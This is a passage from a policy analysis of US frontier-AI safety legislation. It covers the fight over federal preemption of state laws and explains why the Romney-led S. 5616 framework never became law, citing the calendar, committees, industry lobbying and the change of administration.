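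The institute found a weakness in a proposal for mandatory CAISI tests before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed center would have almost no effect. The framework set no deadline, so an understaffed office would have held up every release. Adequate staffing matters under either rule, and probably matters more than which department the staff work for.

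### Federal law and state laws

Congress also has to decide whether a federal overseer should replace state ones. S. 5616 would have left state laws in place. When the senators introduced it in 2024, no state had a frontier safety law in force. By the summer of 2026, California and New York had passed such laws, Illinois had passed a similar bill, and Republicans in particular wanted a federal law to override them.

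Trahan and Obernolte's first draft would have overridden, or "preempted", state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people used AI. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, meaning that federal law would impose similar duties, which state attorneys general could help enforce. The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

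The two sponsors argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines. This is especially true of weapons. If a developer in Texas publishes a dangerous model, a New York law cannot protect New Yorkers well. A single standard would also spare companies from preparing slightly different reports for each state.

Opponents worried that Congress would replace working laws with weaker ones. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" and said it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported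 that the draft also split Democrats, some of whom preferred to compromise while others wanted much broader rules.

Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the clause in the FRONTIER Act. States could not impose new duties on developers about transparency, outside audits or incident reports where these concern catastrophic risk. They could still protect children, apply their general laws and regulate the people who use AI. The summary is a little confusing because it refers to "new" obligations but names three existing state laws as targets.

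Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now backs the bill because of the change, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, also welcomed the change in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still wanted changes. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the remaining preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

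Some Democrats have been trying to protect state laws directly. After Trump signed an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and other senators introduced a bill to repeal it (Office of Sen. Brian Schatz, *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*). Schatz also cosponsored Warner's Safety Board bill, so he and Cruz both supported some federal action on catastrophic risk but disagreed about what the states should give up for it.

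How much power the states give up should depend on how strong the federal overseer is. California's law does not let the state block a model. If Congress created an office that could test models and stop a release, it would have a good reason to replace laws like California's. If the office only collected reports, the public would gain much less from replacing them, and the states would lose the power to write stricter rules later. Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow only narrow, conditional preemption. Congress could, for example, keep the state laws in force until the federal office had hired its staff and completed its first reviews.

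## Why it did not become law

S. 5616 never received a vote in Congress, so no roll call shows who opposed it or why. The evidence must come from the calendar, what the sponsors and party leaders said and did, and what happened to similar bills.

| Date | Event | Days left in the 118th Congress |
|---|---|---|
| April 16, 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran and King publish the framework | 262 |
| May 15 | Schumer's working group publishes its policy roadmap | 233 |
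| June | Romney says his proposal is unlikely to pass that year | About 200 |
| September 20 | Reed and Roger Wicker file a package of amendments to the defense bill | 105 |
| November 5 | Republicans win the White House and the Senate and keep the House | 59 |
| December 18 | Congress passes the defense act | 16 |
| December 19 | The four senators and Hassan introduce S. 5616 | 15 |
| January 3, 2025 | The Congress ends and Romney retires | 0 |
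| January 20 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | |

### The working group's roadmap

The four senators had addressed their letter to Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young, who published their own roadmap two days before the deadline for comments on the framework and did not mention the framework in it. The omission may not have been a deliberate snub, since the roadmap grew out of forums held the previous fall and may have been mostly finished before April.

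Some of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's recommendations would have fitted the framework well. The group asked committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation", a question the four senators had tried to answer a month earlier. It wanted rules based on what a model can do, but was willing to use proxy measures while tests remained poor. The framework's compute threshold is one such measure. The group went further than the framework on secrecy, asking committees to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear weapon designs.

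But the group left these questions to the committees and set no deadline for answering them. In the meantime, it encouraged companies to test their own systems and to hold back any that fell short of industry standards. It was more specific about money, calling for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defense. It also supported several pending bills by number, which it could not do for the framework because the framework was not yet a bill.

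The roadmap's chapter on safeguarding against AI risks fills less than two of about 17 pages of recommendations. The introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios", and a later passage asks committees to estimate the risks of artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most mental work. Roll Call therefore undercounted when it reported that the roadmap and its supporting material mentioned existential risks just once.

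In June the same news site asked Romney whether his proposal would pass that year. "It's unlikely this year because we move as slow as molasses," he said, especially in an election year.

### The defense act

By September, the annual defense bill was one of the few ways left to pass policy before the Congress ended, according to Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024). Members of Congress often attach unrelated measures to this bill because they expect it to pass. The Senate did not plan to debate its version on the floor, so senators had to get amendments into the managers' package, a set of changes that the bill's leaders had agreed on, or into the later negotiations with the House.

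As chair of the Armed Services Committee, Reed filed the Senate's NDAA package with Wicker, the committee's senior Republican. It contained 93 amendments, and the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024) describes the ones on AI. None of these would have created a license or a review before release. The one closest to the framework would have had the president set up ways for AI companies, cloud providers and outside researchers to warn the government about biological, chemical and security risks from AI. The House bill would have had the Pentagon plan a secure place to test models trained on biological data.

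It is unclear whether Reed tried to add any of the framework. He may have proposed part of it privately and failed to get agreement. Any attempt would have been difficult. According to Akin Gump, the amendments in the package had the support of both parties, the Senate's leaders and the committees responsible for each subject. An office in the Commerce Department would therefore have needed the support of Maria Cantwell and Ted Cruz, the chair and senior Republican of the Commerce Committee. Cruz would probably have opposed a federal license in 2024, judging by his objection to Warner's safety board two years later.

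Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, applied a similar custom in 2025. He refused to add a ban on state AI laws to the defense bill because the committees responsible for the subject disagreed, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*.

After the 2024 election, Schumer and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, worked on a package of AI measures to attach to a must-pass bill. The deal "didn't materialize", Axios reported in *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). The defense act that Congress passed on December 18 contained the first, and probably the only, AI provisions of that Congress, according to the law firm Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*.

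A few provisions of the FY 2025 NDAA came close to the senators' concerns. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* welcomed a new duty for a Pentagon council to identify AI models that could threaten national security if an adversary obtained them. It also welcomed a new AI Security Center at the National Security Agency and a policy statement that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear weapons. These provisions assigned work to the government but imposed no testing requirement on private developers.

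The five sponsors introduced S. 5616 the next day, too late to attach it to a defense bill. Romney seems to have known it would not pass. In a release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, he said he hoped it would be "a starting point for discussion" about what Congress and the incoming administration should do.

### How much did time matter?

Fifteen days over the holidays is too little time for almost any controversial bill. This is enough to explain why S. 5616 lapsed.

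The senators published the framework with 262 days left in that Congress and took 247 of them to turn it into a bill, which left 15 days to pass it. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since they took comments for the first month and then had to write the definitions, deadlines and penalties that the framework lacked. But they could have introduced a rougher bill in the summer and revised it in committee, as senators often do.

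An earlier start might not have saved it, though. Cantwell, Todd Young and two colleagues introduced S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on April 18, 2024, two days after the framework came out. They wanted to write the AI Safety Institute into law and have it develop voluntary standards, with no power to stop a release. Their bill had many advantages that S. 5616 lacked:

- Its lead sponsor chaired the committee that would consider it.
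- The working group's roadmap cited part of it with approval.
- The tech industry had signaled support for a more permanent institute, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, an article from a Washington news site.

The Commerce Committee approved S. 4178 in July and had formally sent it to the full Senate by December (U.S. Senate, 2024), but it died there without a vote. Since this milder bill failed despite an eight-month head start, a bill with mandatory reviews and prison sentences would have had a poor chance even if the senators had introduced it in April.

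The Senate could act quickly on AI when nobody objected. On December 3, 2024, it passed Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including those made with AI. The House did not vote on it before the Congress ended, but Cruz reintroduced it in January 2025 and Trump signed it on May 19. It was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated that August. Supporters of the senators' plan had the same new Congress to work with, but in September 2026, more than twenty months into it, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described consensus as elusive.

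### Party leaders and the committee in charge

Schumer and his working group did not adopt the framework, and Schumer's own AI amendment in the defense package was for a Pentagon center on AI-enabled weapons. They seem to have been indifferent to the framework more than opposed to it, though an account of Schumer's talks with Johnson could change that conclusion if it showed that he had pushed for reviews before release. Even then, his support might not have been enough to pass S. 5616, because Senate leaders can schedule a vote but can't easily make the other party's committee leaders agree. Schumer and Johnson could not get their own AI package through.

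The sponsors also had little presence on the Commerce Committee, which received the bill. The official roster in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Calendars, Final* lists only Moran among the committee's 27 members, although FedScoop described all five sponsors as members.

| Senator | Committees in the 118th Congress that bear on the framework |
|---|---|
| Romney | Homeland Security |
| Reed | Armed Services (chair) |
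| Moran | Commerce |
| King | Armed Services; Energy |
| Hassan | Homeland Security |

The Senate generally sends a bill to the committee responsible for its main subject, so the sponsors largely determined which committee would get theirs when they put the new office in the Commerce Department. If they had chosen the Department of Homeland Security, the bill would probably have gone to a committee that included the two sponsors who had led the September 2023 hearing; if they had chosen the Energy Department, it would probably have gone to King's committee. They may have had good reasons to prefer Commerce, but they gave up some influence over the bill's progress.

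This cannot have mattered much in the last two weeks of 2024, when no committee was likely to take up a new bill, but it could have mattered more afterward. The committee's Republicans included Cruz, its next chair; John Thune, the next majority leader; and J.D. Vance, the next vice president. Once Republicans took the majority in January 2025, Moran could have asked Cruz for a hearing on a new version. If he did and Cruz refused, the committee would be a strong explanation for the lack of progress from then on. If he never asked, the sponsors' own priorities would explain more.

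### Industry

Companies tried to influence AI legislation in 2024. IBM, which opposed licensing, had spent $5.6 million with its subsidiaries in 2023 to lobby Congress on AI and other subjects. As many as 100 of its executives came to Washington around the beginning of June 2024 to meet lawmakers, according to Roll Call. These efforts are not evidence that lobbying affected the framework.

Industry may have done more to weaken the proposal than to stop it. By the time the sponsors announced S. 5616, they had replaced the license with a test that developers would run themselves. Moran said in the announcement that they had written the bill after hearing from the tech industry, the government and others. The sponsors never explained the change, however, and they might have made it to win over Republicans after the election.

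Industry opposition is a weak explanation for the bill's failure. Companies had hardly any time to lobby against S. 5616, and they did not all agree about licensing. S. 4178 also failed, even though the industry liked its central idea. Lobbying reports that named the framework, or letters from companies to Romney's office, would make this explanation much stronger.

### The change of administration

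Joe Biden was president until after S. 5616 expired, so Trump could not have vetoed it. Trump's election could have discouraged senators from taking up the bill, but the effect on Republicans was mixed. NOTUS reported that in the last weeks of the Congress, some Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats about making the AI Safety Institute permanent, even though Trump's platform promised to repeal the executive order that led to the institute.

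Trump kept the promise on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, when he revoked Executive Order 14110 along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". The sponsors had put "American Dominance" in their bill's title a month earlier, perhaps to appeal to the incoming administration.

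The revocation came 17 days after S. 5616 had lapsed, so it cannot have caused the bill's failure. It did strengthen the senators' original argument for a permanent framework, since one signature was enough to remove Biden's reporting rules. It also showed that the White House would be unsympathetic to a similar bill. Mintz had expected the incoming Republican majorities to favor deregulation and research spending over substantial new rules.

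The change of administration explains what happened in 2025 better than what happened in 2024. Even then, it did not rule out everything the senators wanted. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute under a new name, as Nextgov/FCW notes. In September 2026 Trump still opposed regulation, according to the Roll Call article, even as Thune negotiated the Senate bill on blocking unsafe models. That draft would also have overridden state AI laws, Stan reports, which gave Republicans a reason to support it that S. 5616 lacked.

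### Romney's departure and the other sponsors

Romney introduced S. 5616 fifteen days before he left the Senate on January 3, 2025. He had raised the idea of licensing at the 2023 hearing, his office had collected the comments, and his name came first on both the framework and the bill. A bill needs someone to keep asking for hearings and cosponsors, and Romney, who had done most of the work on this one, could no longer do that as a senator.

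Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who both stayed in the Senate, followed their 2023 licensing plan with a testing bill in September 2025. They faced the same president and party leaders as Romney's former partners did.

Four of the five sponsors of S. 5616 stayed in the Senate, and any of them could have reintroduced it with few changes. None appears to have done so by December 2026. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), a June press release from Senator Chris Coons's office, mentioned Reed's part in the 2024 framework but not S. 5616 or a successor. The omission suggests that there was no successor but doesn't prove it, because a press release on another bill might leave such things out. Part of the framework's approach has reappeared in a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, listed by Steptoe, that would halt the construction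 of AI data centers until Congress passes a law meeting several conditions, including government approval of AI products before release. The review would also cover privacy and civil rights, so it is much broader than anything Romney proposed.

Reed has stayed active on AI, mostly through his work on defense. He chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee when Congress passed the 2024 defense act, and by November 2025 he was its senior Democrat. He used that position to protect state AI rules instead of adding federal ones. That month, he told Semafor that he was trying to keep a ban on state AI laws out of the defense bill, according to *Democrats fighting to preserve states' ability to regulate AI* (2025). The Washington Examiner reported that he considered the ban a giveaway to large technology companies. Congress left the ban out of the bill.

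The bill that he and Coons introduced in June 2026, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, concerns the Pentagon's use of AI. It would require that human operators be able to monitor an autonomous system, notice when it behaves in unintended ways, and switch it off. In this respect it goes beyond the framework, which left out loss of control. It would also bar the Pentagon from using AI to make decisions about nuclear weapons or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. But it would not affect a company that wanted to release a dangerous model to the public.

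On July 1, 2025, Moran, King, Hassan and Reed were in the 99-to-1 Senate majority that voted to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removing it. The vote left states free to write safety laws such as the one California passed two months later. It is weak evidence of whether Moran, King and Hassan still wanted a federal review of frontier models, since Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it.
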